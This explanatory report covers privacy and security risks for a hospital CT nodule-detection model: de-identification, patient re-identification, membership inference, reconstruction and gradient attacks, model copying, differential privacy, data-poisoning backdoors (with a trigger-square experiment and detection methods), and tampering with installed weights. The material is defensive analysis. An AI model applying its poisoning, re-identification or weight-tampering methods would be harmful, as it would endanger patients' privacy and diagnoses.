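Most of the open servers are probably clinical archives rather than training stores. The closest evidence of exposed training data is the 107 servers in Huq and Alves's count that ran pynetdicom, a programming library popular with researchers. Open clinical archives still matter to anyone who holds training data, because a thief can use named scans from an archive to identify patients in a collection without names.

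### Taking the patient out of the scan

De-identification means removing whatever connects a scan to a person. The name, birth date and hospital number in the DICOM header are easy to find, but it is easier to miss the referring doctor, the exact time of the scan or a typed comment about the patient's job. Scanner makers also add private fields whose contents the standard doesn't define, and these sometimes repeat the name. Each file also has unique identifiers, long numbers that the PACS uses to find it, so anyone who can search the PACS could use one to look up the patient.

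Some images have the patient's name in the picture itself. Ultrasound machines often write it along the top, and so do programs that save screenshots or digitise old film. Clearing the header doesn't remove this text. Text-recognition software catches most of it, but for the nodule detector it would be simpler to reject any file that isn't an original CT slice.

The DICOM standard has a procedure for all this, the Basic Application Level Confidentiality Profile. It lists hundreds of header fields and gives an action for each, such as deleting the value, blanking it or putting in a dummy. Software following the profile replaces the unique identifiers consistently, so that the 300 slices of one scan stay together under new numbers. On its own, the profile leaves burned-in text and faces alone. Those need options, and further options keep information that the basic profile would remove:

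| Option | Effect | Relevance to the nodule detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Pixel Data | Removes text from the picture | Needed if screenshots or digitised films get in |
| Clean Recognizable Visual Features | Removes or disguises faces | Needed for head scans, rarely for chests |
| Clean Descriptors | Takes identifying words out of free text | Keeps descriptions that help to sort scans |
| Retain Longitudinal Temporal Information | Keeps real or shifted dates | Shifted dates still show how fast a nodule grew |
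| Retain Patient Characteristics | Keeps details such as age, sex and weight | Lets the manufacturer test accuracy in different groups |
| Retain UIDs | Keeps the original unique identifiers | Best avoided, as it leaves a link to the PACS |

The description "de-identified with the DICOM profile" therefore means little until the hospital lists the options it used, because a collection with real dates and original identifiers could meet that description and still be easy to trace to patients.

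### Putting the name back

Even a perfectly cleaned file contains the patient's anatomy. A head scan includes the skin, which ordinary viewing software can draw as a face. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software* (2019), Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues photographed 84 volunteers who had had a head MRI and rebuilt a face from each scan. Face-recognition software then compared the photographs with the rebuilt faces, ranking the right scan first for 70 volunteers (83%) and among the top five for 80 (95%).

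The test was easier than a real attack because the software chose from only 84 people, and the right person was always among them. Someone comparing a scan with photographs of everyone in a city would get many more false matches. But an attacker often knows roughly who is in a dataset, for example that a politician had a scan at a certain hospital.

Chest X-rays don't show a patient's face, but X-rays from the same patient can also be matched. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It was right for 95.55% of pairs. When they used it to find the X-ray in the test set most similar to a given one, the top match was from the same patient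 99.6% of the time. It could recognise patients even when the two images were taken ten years apart. On collections from other hospitals, the top match was correct up to 94.4% of the time.

Matching two X-rays identifies the patient only if one of them is named. An attacker who has a named X-ray, perhaps from an open PACS, can use it to find the same patient in a research collection that also lists diagnoses. The study did not test CT, but a chest CT shows the same ribs and spine in more detail, and software can turn it into a simulated X-ray. The nodule detector's scans may therefore be at risk too.

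The usual defence for head scans is defacing, in which software deletes or blurs the face, but it only partly works. In *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (2021), Schwarz and colleagues matched 97% of 157 volunteers' scans to their photographs before defacing, and still matched 28% to 38% after using popular defacing programs. In *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained an image generator to restore deleted faces. The restored faces were closer in shape to the patients' real faces than an average face was. This suggests that defacing will give less protection as image generators improve, though it doesn't show that someone could recognise the patients.

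Many researchers object that defacing also makes the scan less useful. A model for sinus disease or eye tumours needs the region that the software deletes, and deleting it can shift brain measurements. Gao and colleagues found that the facial part of a head MRI helped to predict muscle density elsewhere in the body, and that the predictions got worse after defacing.

Schwarz and colleagues replace the face with an average one instead of deleting it. Replacement disturbed brain measurements less than deletion in most of their comparisons, though the differences were modest. Research on the face itself still needs intact scans, so it makes more sense to restrict who can reach them. Defacing is more useful for a collection that thousands of strangers will download.

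### What HIPAA and the GDPR require

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to hospitals, insurers and their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost anyone who handles personal data and gives health data extra protection.

| | HIPAA | GDPR |
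|---|---|---|
| When protection ends | The holder removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify the patient from the rest, or an expert finds the risk "very small" | Nobody could identify the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use |
| Security | Risk analysis, access controls and activity logs; encryption where "reasonable and appropriate" | Measures that suit the risk, with encryption and pseudonymisation as examples |
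| Contractors | A business associate agreement | A contract that limits the contractor to written instructions, controls subcontracting and requires deletion or return of the data at the end |
| Breach notice | Patients within 60 days of discovery at the latest; also the regulator and, for large breaches, the media | The regulator within 72 hours unless a risk is unlikely; patients if the risk is high |

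HIPAA's 18 identifiers include full-face photographs "and any comparable images". Whether a head MRI is comparable is debatable, but given Schwarz and colleagues' results, an expert would struggle to call the re-identification risk very small for an intact scan that anyone can download.

HIPAA may not bind the manufacturer. A manufacturer is a business associate under HIPAA if it de-identifies scans on a hospital's behalf, but generally not if it receives scans to develop its own product. In the second case, its duties come from its contract with the hospital. Once the scans are properly de-identified, HIPAA no longer applies to the annotation company either. A hospital that wants encryption, deletion dates or prompt warning of a theft has to write them into the contract.

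It is harder to take scans outside the scope of the GDPR. Replacing names with codes is pseudonymisation, and coded scans generally remain personal data because someone holds the list that links codes to patients. In September 2025, in a case about a failed bank, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data may not be personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. The same CT could therefore be personal data for the hospital but not for the manufacturer. A manufacturer relying on this ruling would have to explain why the kind of matching Packhäuser and colleagues demonstrated isn't realistic.

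Breach notice can be slow. Vital Imaging spent a year working out whose details were in its stolen files, finishing on 19 February 2026, and issued its public notice 55 days later. HIPAA's 60-day limit for notice starts when an organisation discovers a breach, so a long review doesn't extend it. The company may have warned some patients earlier, but its public notice mentions no earlier warning and doesn't give the number of people affected. Strong encryption can remove the duty to notify patients under either law if the thief didn't get the key.

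In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stricter HIPAA Security Rule. Organisations can currently forgo encryption if they document why, but the proposal would require encryption in most cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The hospital cyber crackdown explained*. Hospitals would also need written confirmation every 12 months that their business associates have certain technical safeguards.

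None of this is law yet. The government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists the revision as a "long-term action" and projects a decision in July 2027, fourteen months later than its previous estimate, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. Paula Stannard, who directs the office that enforces HIPAA, said the office had not decided which of the proposals, if any, to adopt (TechTarget, *OCR director defends HIPAA updates*). The office issued a final HIPAA rule in November 2026, but it changes the separate Privacy Rule and deals mainly with patients' access to their records and care coordination. The security changes are still expected in 2027, according to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026).

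### Which controls make the most difference?

The most effective control is to collect less, because data the manufacturer never receives can't be stolen from it. The nodule detector needs only the lungs, the scan geometry and a few other header fields, so the hospital could crop out the neck and abdomen and delete the remaining fields before sending the files. The list that links codes to patients should also stay at the hospital, since the manufacturer doesn't need it for training. The drawback is that the manufacturer may later want a field it gave up, for instance to find out why the detector does badly on one type of scanner.

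The next protection is an enclave, a locked-down computing environment that holds the only working copy of the data. Engineers send their code to the enclave, and radiologists at the annotation company mark nodules through a remote screen that doesn't let them download files. This eliminates the workstation copy and the annotation copy. Someone could still photograph the screen, but couldn't practically copy all 12 million images that way. The finished model leaves the enclave and may carry traces of patient data.

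Encryption gives less protection if the same account controls both the data and the key. Cloud storage normally decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it, so a thief with an engineer's password gets readable scans. The manufacturer can keep the keys in a separate account under different administrators, with one key for each hospital. A thief then has to break into both accounts, and a single lost key exposes only one hospital's patients. Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020), in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, also list encrypted DICOM files among the available security measures. These files stay unreadable after someone copies them to a laptop, until that person opens them with the key.

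Rahi and colleagues found that some of the attackers that target hospitals log in with valid accounts. Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use such an account. Engineers tend to paste permanent access keys into scripts that end up in shared folders. A key that expires after an hour has usually stopped working by the time a thief finds it.

Logging doesn't prevent theft, but it can alert staff in time to stop one in progress. Copying 6 terabytes takes more than 13 hours on a connection of one gigabit per second. An alarm based only on the volume of data read would work poorly, because every training run also reads the whole collection. A better alarm would go off when an unfamiliar account reads thousands of scans, or when data goes somewhere other than the training machines. Some cloud services don't record reads of individual files unless the customer turns that on. Without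 those records, the manufacturer may never learn which patients to warn.

Deletion is the last protection because it only helps after the work is done, but data that nobody deletes can still leak ten years later. Deletion is also hard to prove. An annotation company can certify that it deleted its files, but a certificate can't rule out a forgotten copy. If the company only ever held encrypted files, the manufacturer can destroy the key and keep the log entry as evidence. This also makes the backups unreadable, except for any scans that someone saved in decrypted form.

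### A signed list of digests

None of these controls detects changes to the data. To detect them, the manufacturer can calculate a digest for every scan file and every set of nodule marks, list the digests and sign the list. The digests for 12 million images take up less than 400 megabytes. Before each training run, a program recalculates the digests and compares them with the list.

The comparison reveals deleted and added files as well as edited ones, because a deleted file leaves an entry with no matching file and an added file has no entry. As with a model file, the signature reveals whether someone has rewritten the list, provided that the manufacturer keeps the signing key outside the training store. The list also needs a version number. Otherwise an intruder could restore last year's data and list together, and the signature would still be valid.

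A signed list of file digests cannot detect theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. It also cannot detect data poisoning that happened before the list was signed. Each hospital can reduce that risk by signing its own list when it exports the scans. The hospital has to sign after de-identification, which changes every file and therefore every digest.

The manufacturer should keep the list of digests private. Someone who has a copy of a patient's exported file could calculate its digest, find it in a published list and learn that the patient is in the collection. If the manufacturer also records which files it sent to the annotation company, then after a theft the hospitals can match those entries to their own patients and start writing letters within days.

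## Can patient data be recovered from the trained model?

Deleting the training scans doesn't remove everything a model learned from them. The nodule detector's weights contain no image files, but training adjusts them to fit particular patients' scans, and some of those patients leave traces. An attacker could try to exploit them in four ways:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Does it work if the model returns only a score? |
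|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The patient's scan and the model's score for it | Whether the scan was in the training set | Yes |
| Reconstruction | Usually the weights, or a model that generates images | A training image or a close copy | Poorly, because a score carries very little information |
| Gradient attack | The update a hospital sends during shared training | The images behind that update | No |
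| Model copying | Many images and the model's scores for them | A working imitation of the model | Yes, with many queries |

### Was this patient in the training set?

Models tend to give slightly higher confidence scores to scans they were trained on. In membership inference, an attacker uses this difference to infer whether a patient's scan was in the training data. The attacker submits the scan and compares the model's score with scores from reference models, which are similar models whose training data the attacker knows or can guess. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) links the attack's success to overfitting, because an overfitted model gives noticeably higher scores to its training examples.

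The largest test on medical models is by Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin conditions. For each one they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They then calculated how well an attacker could tell the two groups apart:

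AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' confidence in that record, calculated separately for models trained with and without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if confidence on the paper's logarithmic scale averages 3 with the record and 2 without it, and the standard deviation is 0.5 in both groups, the AUC is about 0.92.

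Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than guessing. But in every dataset it worked very well on a small group of patients, even though Knolle and colleagues had taken steps to prevent overfitting. On the skin photographs, the share of records for which the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero with the smallest network to about one in ten with a much larger one. Unusual patients were more exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most vulnerable 1% of records as in the whole dataset. The average risk for the nodule detector could therefore be low even if patients with rare diseases face a serious risk.

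Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using only one downloaded reference model and no graphics processor. The attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The patients in the training set came from a different hospital than those outside it, so differences between the hospitals' images may explain some of this success.

A manufacturer can reduce the leak through ordinary design choices, such as the type of classifier. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small classifiers on the output of existing image models, using X-rays from 15,000 patients in the CheXpert collection. With the same image model, a linear classifier had a membership AUC of 0.694, compared with 0.907 for a small neural network. The linear classifier was also slightly better at diagnosis. The image model had been trained partly on CheXpert, so these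 figures may not apply at a new hospital. Removing information about age, sex and race from the image model's output did not change the leak.

The degree of harm from membership inference is disputed. The attacker generally needs to have the patient's scan already, and *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership doesn't by itself indicate a privacy risk. For the nodule detector, the attacker would learn only that one of three hospitals had contributed the scan. But if the manufacturer had trained the detector only on lung cancer patients, a successful attack would reveal the patient's cancer diagnosis.

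The same traces can affect a patient's care without any attacker. In *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) studied returning patients whose old records were in the training data. Predictions on their new records shifted towards their earlier state of health, in a few cases by more than 70 percentage points. In simulated use, the models missed more new conditions in these patients than models trained without their records. The increase was modest, and the simulation included no clinician who might have caught the misses. Still, a patient whose clear chest CT helped train the nodule detector might be slightly more likely to have a later nodule missed. De-identification makes this hard to prevent, because the hospital can't easily tell which patients were in the training set.

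### Getting the images back

Recovering an image is much harder than confirming that it was in the training set. A membership attack only has to determine a yes or no, while reconstructing a single CT slice means recovering hundreds of thousands of pixel values. An attacker who sends scans to the nodule detector and reads the scores learns little about those values.

Access to the weights helps an attacker recover patient data, and a simple model isn't necessarily safer. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) notes that an attacker can sometimes calculate a training record exactly from a logistic regression model, one of the simplest types used in medicine. To do this, the attacker must know every other record in the training set, which is rare outside a privacy test.

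Models that generate images are a bigger problem because they can output a patient's scan directly. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic images, and researchers use them to make synthetic scans to share in place of real ones. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained such models on coronary CT, knee MRI, brain MRI and chest X-rays. They generated as many synthetic images as there were training images, then used a separate network to look for copies, including rotated or slightly altered ones.

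On average, 37.2% of the training images appeared among the synthetic ones, and 68.7% of the synthetic images were copies. The worst result was for coronary CT, where 91.7% of one model's images were copies. In manual checks, the copy detector wrongly flagged between 5% and 15% of the images that a person judged to be new, which is too few to explain the result. The training sets were small, from 242 CT volumes to 10,000 X-rays. Dar and colleagues found less copying with more data, smaller models and data augmentation (training on altered versions of each image), and more copying when models were trained for too long.

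Diffusion models seem to copy more than the older generators known as GANs, according to *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images* (2023), which compared the two on brain MRI and chest X-rays. An outsider who receives a synthetic dataset may not know which images are copies, because they can't compare it with the originals as Dar and colleagues did. But *MemControl* (2024) points out that an attacker with partial information could use patient-matching software to connect a copied image to a patient. Packhäuser and colleagues' X-ray matcher is one example of such software. Some membership attacks are designed for medical diffusion models. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one that measures how accurately the model can rebuild an image at selected levels of detail.

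The nodule detector doesn't generate images, but if its manufacturer made synthetic CTs to share with the annotation company, it would first need to check them for copies of real patient scans.

### Recovering scans from training updates

In federated learning, hospitals train a model together without sending their scans anywhere. A central server sends each hospital the current weights. The hospital calculates how to change them to fit its own scans and returns that update. The server then combines the updates and starts the next round. The three hospitals could have trained the nodule detector this way, and the manufacturer would not have needed a training store.

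A training update is calculated from patient scans, so it can reveal them. It is based mainly on the gradient, which lists how much each weight should change to reduce the error. In the simplest kind of network layer, the gradient for one image is that image multiplied by an error term, so the image can be read almost directly from the gradient. In a large batch, the gradients of many images are added together, which makes them much harder to separate.

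In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) tested an attack by a malicious server that could redesign the network and make the hospitals train on one image at a time. They tested it on RadImageNet, which has 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, and on sets of 10,000 skin images and 131 liver CTs. Without added protection, the server recovered practically every image in all three datasets.

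These conditions strongly favour the attacker, and a hospital that checked the network's design would notice the change. The paper's 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, also reports a run in which the server could change the network but not the batch size. With the real batch of 3,328 images, the attack recovered less than 5% of RadImageNet, which would still be tens of thousands of images.

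### Copying the model

An attacker can copy a model by sending it many images, recording its answers, and training a new network to give the same ones. The attacker does not need the original weights or training data. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz used ordinary photographs unrelated to the classifiers' tasks to copy several image classifiers, including one that grades diabetic eye disease. The copies kept most of the originals' accuracy.

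Copying a model harms the manufacturer most, but it may also affect patients. An attacker can study a copy without query limits or logs to find inputs that also mislead the original. It is less clear how much a copy reveals about the patients in the training data, since it is trained on the original's outputs rather than on those patients' scans.

About a quarter of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern theft of intellectual property. One response is watermarking. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that outline organs or lesions to respond to a secret trigger with a hidden pattern, which appears as a QR code when the owner analyses the output. This worked more than 95% of the time on one widely used model and reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. The watermark fails if the service returns only final outlines without the underlying probabilities,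 and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about any one patient, regardless of the attack. It works by adding random noise during training, so that the finished model would have been almost as likely without that patient. Formally:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, D and D′ are training sets that differ only in one patient's data, and S is any set of possible trained models. The inequality must hold for every patient, and also with D and D′ swapped.

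Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits how much one patient's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails, and researchers usually set it no higher than one divided by the number of records. If both ε and δ were zero, the model could learn nothing from any patient's data.

Suppose an attacker's membership test wrongly flags 1% of the patients who were not in the training set. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, e^ε is about 2.718, so the test can correctly flag at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%, of the patients who were in the training set. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so it does not restrict how many of those patients the test can flag.

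One step of private training for the nodule detector would go like this:

1. The software picks a random batch of patients.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each patient, combining all of that patient's scans.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, while one of length 0.6 stays as it is.
4. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise to every entry, divides by the batch size B and adjusts the weights.
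5. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much of the budget has gone, based on the amount of noise, the share of patients in each batch and the number of steps so far. Training stops before it exceeds the budget.

In symbols, with gᵢ as patient i's gradient:

update = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC, where a larger σ means more privacy. Without clipping, one very unusual patient could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide. The noise affects training less on large datasets, because they allow bigger batches and the noise doesn't grow with batch size.

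Many developers clip the gradient of each scan instead of each patient because it is simpler. The guarantee then covers one scan, and it is weaker for patients who contributed several. With five scans and ε = 1 for each, a patient's ε could be as high as 5, which would raise e^ε from 2.7 to 148. In their work on memorisation bias, Knolle and colleagues tested private training on heart recordings. Per-record protection at ε = 1 still left detectable effects on many returning patients' predictions, whereas per-patient protection almost eliminated them. They achieved per-patient protection by keeping only one record from each patient, which also reduced accuracy somewhat.

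### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Ziller and colleagues trained models with different privacy budgets and compared the models' accuracy with two measures of risk. The first is a mathematical upper limit on the risk from a worst-case attacker who already has the target image. The second is the share of images that the malicious server recovered. An image counted as recovered if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

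| Privacy budget (ε) | RadImageNet accuracy | RadImageNet worst-case risk | Liver tumour accuracy | Liver worst-case risk | Recovered in the test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 0.00% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 3.0% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 32 (liver: 20) | 70.0% | 13.2% | 5.6% | 74.2% | 0% |
| 10¹² (liver: 10⁹) | 70.8% | 100% | 29.7% | 100% | 0% |
| No differential privacy | 71.8% | 100% | 28.4% | 100% | 100% |

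Accuracy for RadImageNet is a correlation between the model's predictions and the correct labels, so guessing scores zero. For liver tumours, it is the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one.

Strong privacy lowered the RadImageNet model's score by about seven points, but it made the liver tumour model useless. The liver dataset had only 131 scans, and tumours fill a tiny part of each. The nodule detector also has to detect small spots, so it might lose a lot of accuracy at ε = 1, though its 40,000 scans would limit the loss.

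Surprisingly, the privacy budget of a billion or more in the fourth row stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, even though it gives essentially no formal guarantee. The attack depends on exact gradients, so even a little noise disrupts it. Ziller and colleagues conclude that it is negligent to train on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

This shows protection only against the attack they tried. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) makes the general point that attack tests measure exposure but cannot establish differential privacy. The mathematical worst case is still 100%, so a better attack might recover images despite the noise. The 80% threshold is also debatable, because a blurry reconstruction could fall below it and still be good enough for patient-matching software.

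Ziller and colleagues accept in the preprint that future attacks might do better, and they don't recommend arbitrarily large privacy budgets. But they argue that developers who reject strong privacy because of its drawbacks usually use none at all, and that a little noise is better than none. This argument is persuasive for reconstruction attacks, but such large budgets offer no guarantee against membership inference, which Ziller and colleagues consider of very low practical relevance. In their audit, Knolle and colleagues treat membership inference as a serious risk for some patients and find that stopping it for everyone requires per-patient protection. A manufacturer using a privacy budget of a billion should therefore describe it as a precaution against known reconstruction attacks, and should state the number if it calls the model "differentially private".

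### Do federated learning and query limits help?

Federated learning removes the central store of scans, which is probably its main security benefit, but it does not protect the finished model. Anyone who can query the nodule detector can attempt membership inference, wherever it was trained.

Secure aggregation protects the updates on their way to the server. Each pair of hospitals agrees on random numbers, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates, so the server gets the total without seeing any single hospital's contribution. With only three hospitals, this protection fails if two of them share their updates with the server, which can then subtract them from the total to find the third. The total may also reveal something about individual patients unless the hospitals add noise.

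Query limits work well against copying the model. If an attacker needs 50,000 queries and the service allows 1,000 a day, copying takes 50 days and is easy to spot in the logs. Query limits are much less useful against membership inference, which may need only one query per patient and looks like normal use.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) lists restricting access to confidence scores among the standard defences. The nodule detector could show "low", "medium" or "high" instead of a score such as 0.87, which would give an attacker less to compare, but radiologists may want the exact score. None of these limits stop an intruder who copies the model file from the hospital's server, because they can then run the model as often as they like.

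The team that ran the patient-level audit wants developers to assess the risk to individual patients before releasing a model (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026). For the nodule detector, this would mean training many extra models, which takes a lot of computation with full-size CTs. The audit reduced the computation by shrinking most images to 64 × 64 pixels.

### Are the weights personal data?

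If the weights count as personal data under the GDPR, sending the model file to a hospital means sharing patient data, and theft of the file may be a notifiable breach. A patient could also ask the manufacturer to erase their data from the model, which might require retraining it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using any means reasonably likely to be used could extract training patients' data from it or obtain that data through queries. The opinion lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks that developers should test models against. France's authority,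 the CNIL, took a similar case-by-case approach in its 2025 guidance.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because their weights hold only fragments of words and the relationships between them. That argument doesn't easily apply to a diffusion model that reproduces patients' scans, and such a model would be very hard to call anonymous.

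The nodule detector is harder to judge. An attacker is unlikely to reconstruct a CT scan from its scores, but a membership attack might succeed for a few unusual patients. The manufacturer could argue that the attacker would already need those patients' scans and would learn little more. To make that argument to a regulator, the manufacturer would need attack results for individual patients, not just an average. Until it has those results, it would be safer to treat the model file as patient data by encrypting it, restricting who can copy it, and recording every copy.

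## What happens when someone alters the weights, the image or the result?

To make the nodule detector miss a cancer or report one that isn't there, someone has to alter its training data, its installed weights, an incoming scan or an outgoing result. Copying the model file alone doesn't change the detector's results.

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | What the radiologist would see | What could reveal it |
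|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A job collecting or marking scans | Normal results, except on certain scans | Tests of the training set and weights; a pattern in missed cancers |
| Model file on the server | Permission to write to the server's disk | Plausible marks and scores | A check of the file's digest or signature |
| Weights in GPU memory | Permission to run programs on the same GPU | Probably nonsense | Regular runs on a scan with a known answer |
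| Scan | A position on the hospital network, or access to the PACS | A convincing tumour, or healthy lung where a tumour was | A signature made by the scanner; a repeat scan |
| Result | Permission to change files on the server, gateway or PACS | A missing mark or a different score | A comparison with the server's own log |

### How a model learns a backdoor

Data poisoning can make a model worse, but a backdoor is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker adds a small bright square to the corner of some training scans that contain nodules, and deletes the radiologists' marks from those scans. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on every scan. The model learns what a nodule looks like from the clean scans. On the poisoned scans, a nodule is visible but unmarked, so the error falls only if the model also learns not to report nodules when the square is present. No clean scan contains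 the square, so nothing else in the training data corrects this behavior.

The finished detector finds nodules unless the scan contains the square. The manufacturer tests it on scans without the square, so its measured accuracy stays high.

In the laboratory studies that Abtahi and colleagues reviewed, attacks with 100 to 500 poisoned images on the type of network common in radiology worked on 70% to 95% of inputs containing the trigger. Many of those experiments used ordinary photographs. Abtahi and colleagues attribute the success of so few images to repetition, since three to five passes through the training data turn 250 poisoned images into 750 to 1,250 exposures to the trigger. This explanation is incomplete, because training repeats each clean image just as often. It probably matters more that no clean images contradict the trigger.

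A bright square works as a trigger only if someone also adds it to the patient's scan at the hospital, and a person who can do that could alter the scan in other ways. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, the trigger is instead a trait of the patients. A hospital insider adds 250 to 300 poisoned images to a collection of a million, and a pneumonia detector then misses the disease in one demographic group. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that this would take 6 to 12 months to discover, because the errors would resemble known inequalities in care. That estimate is expert judgement. The attack would also probably need many more images than they suggest, because correctly labelled images from the same group would counteract the poisoned ones.

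### A backdoor experiment on chest X-rays

A preprint from September 2026 tests both a backdoor and a way to find it. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, used 4,708 training images from PneumoniaMNIST, a public set of chest X-rays shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. Tamang added a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. The figures are averages over five training runs:

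| Poisoned images | Pneumonia images with the square that the model called normal | Accuracy on clean test images | Poisoned images found by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% | n/a |
| 1% (about 47) | 98.9% | 86.9% | 99.6% |
| 5% (235) | 99.9% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| 10% (471) | 100% | 75.6% | 99.5% |

About 47 images were enough to plant a backdoor that almost always worked, without reducing ordinary accuracy. The drop in accuracy at 10% comes largely from one run that reached 46.8%, a result Tamang could not explain. The other four runs averaged 82.8%, somewhat below the clean model.

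The detection method relies on activations, the numbers a network calculates internally as it processes an image. The network labels a poisoned image "normal" because of the square, so the activations should differ from those for a truly normal image. Tamang combined two established tests, applying each to all the training images that share a label.

The first test, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations vary most and scores each image by how far it lies along that direction:

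score = [(a − ā) · v]²

Here a is the image's activations, ā is the average for its label and v is the direction. Poisoned images tend to score high.

The second test, activation clustering, sorts the images with a given label into two groups and flags the smaller one as poisoned. Because the test always produces two groups, even from clean data, Tamang's version flags the smaller group only if it contains at most 35% of those images. The combined score gives equal weight to an image's rank in the first test and its flag in the second.

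On the X-rays, the combined score had an AUC of at least 0.996 at every level of poisoning, while the AUC for spectral signatures alone fell from 0.986 to 0.894 as the poisoning increased. Clustering raised no false alarms in five runs on clean X-rays, and it did so well by itself that the benefit of combining the tests is unclear. In the one run that Tamang examined, flagging an image only when both tests agreed reduced the share of poisoned images found from 100% to 61.7%, and there were no false alarms to remove.

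The method failed badly on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten categories. With 10% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time, but clustering found none of the poisoned images and the combined AUC was 0.545, close to guessing. Poisoned images made up half of the target category, compared with at most 28% on the X-rays, so the smaller group may have exceeded the 35% limit. Tamang considers this explanation likely but unconfirmed, and cannot explain why spectral signatures failed.

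Clustering also wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean photographs in one run and 3.0% in another, but none in the other three. At a 3% rate, the manufacturer of the nodule detector would have to recheck 1,200 of its 40,000 scans unnecessarily.

It is hard to say how well the method would work on the nodule detector. One CT slice has more than 300 times as many pixels as these X-rays, and the detector marks positions instead of labeling whole images. Tamang tested only one kind of trigger, a visible square, and none designed to evade detection. The method also needs both the weights and the full training set, so the manufacturer could use it but a hospital could not.

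Abtahi and colleagues propose running a model already in use alongside its earlier versions and other companies' models, and having radiologists review the cases where the models disagree. This could expose a backdoor that arrived with the latest version, but nobody has validated the proposal. It wouldn't help if all the versions learned from the same poisoned scans.

### Changing the installed weights

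An attacker with an administrator's password for the hospital's server can replace the model file, for example with a copy retrained to ignore small nodules. The detector would start normally and keep producing plausible marks. Checking the file's digest or signature would reveal the replacement, unless the attacker can also tamper with the check. Some model file formats can also carry malicious code.

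An attacker can also add to a model without retraining it. Manufacturers often compile a model before release to optimise it for a particular type of processor. The attacker can then attach a small second network that overrides the original output when it detects a trigger in a scan. This requires no training data from the manufacturer and leaves the original weights unchanged. A check of the weights alone would miss it, so the digest has to cover the whole compiled file.

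A check of the file on disk can't detect changes to the copy in GPU memory. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, and repeatedly reading one row at high speed can disturb the charge in nearby rows until a bit flips. This attack, called Rowhammer, has been known on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card.

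The attack produced eight bit flips in total on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, and error correction had to be off. The same attack produced no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

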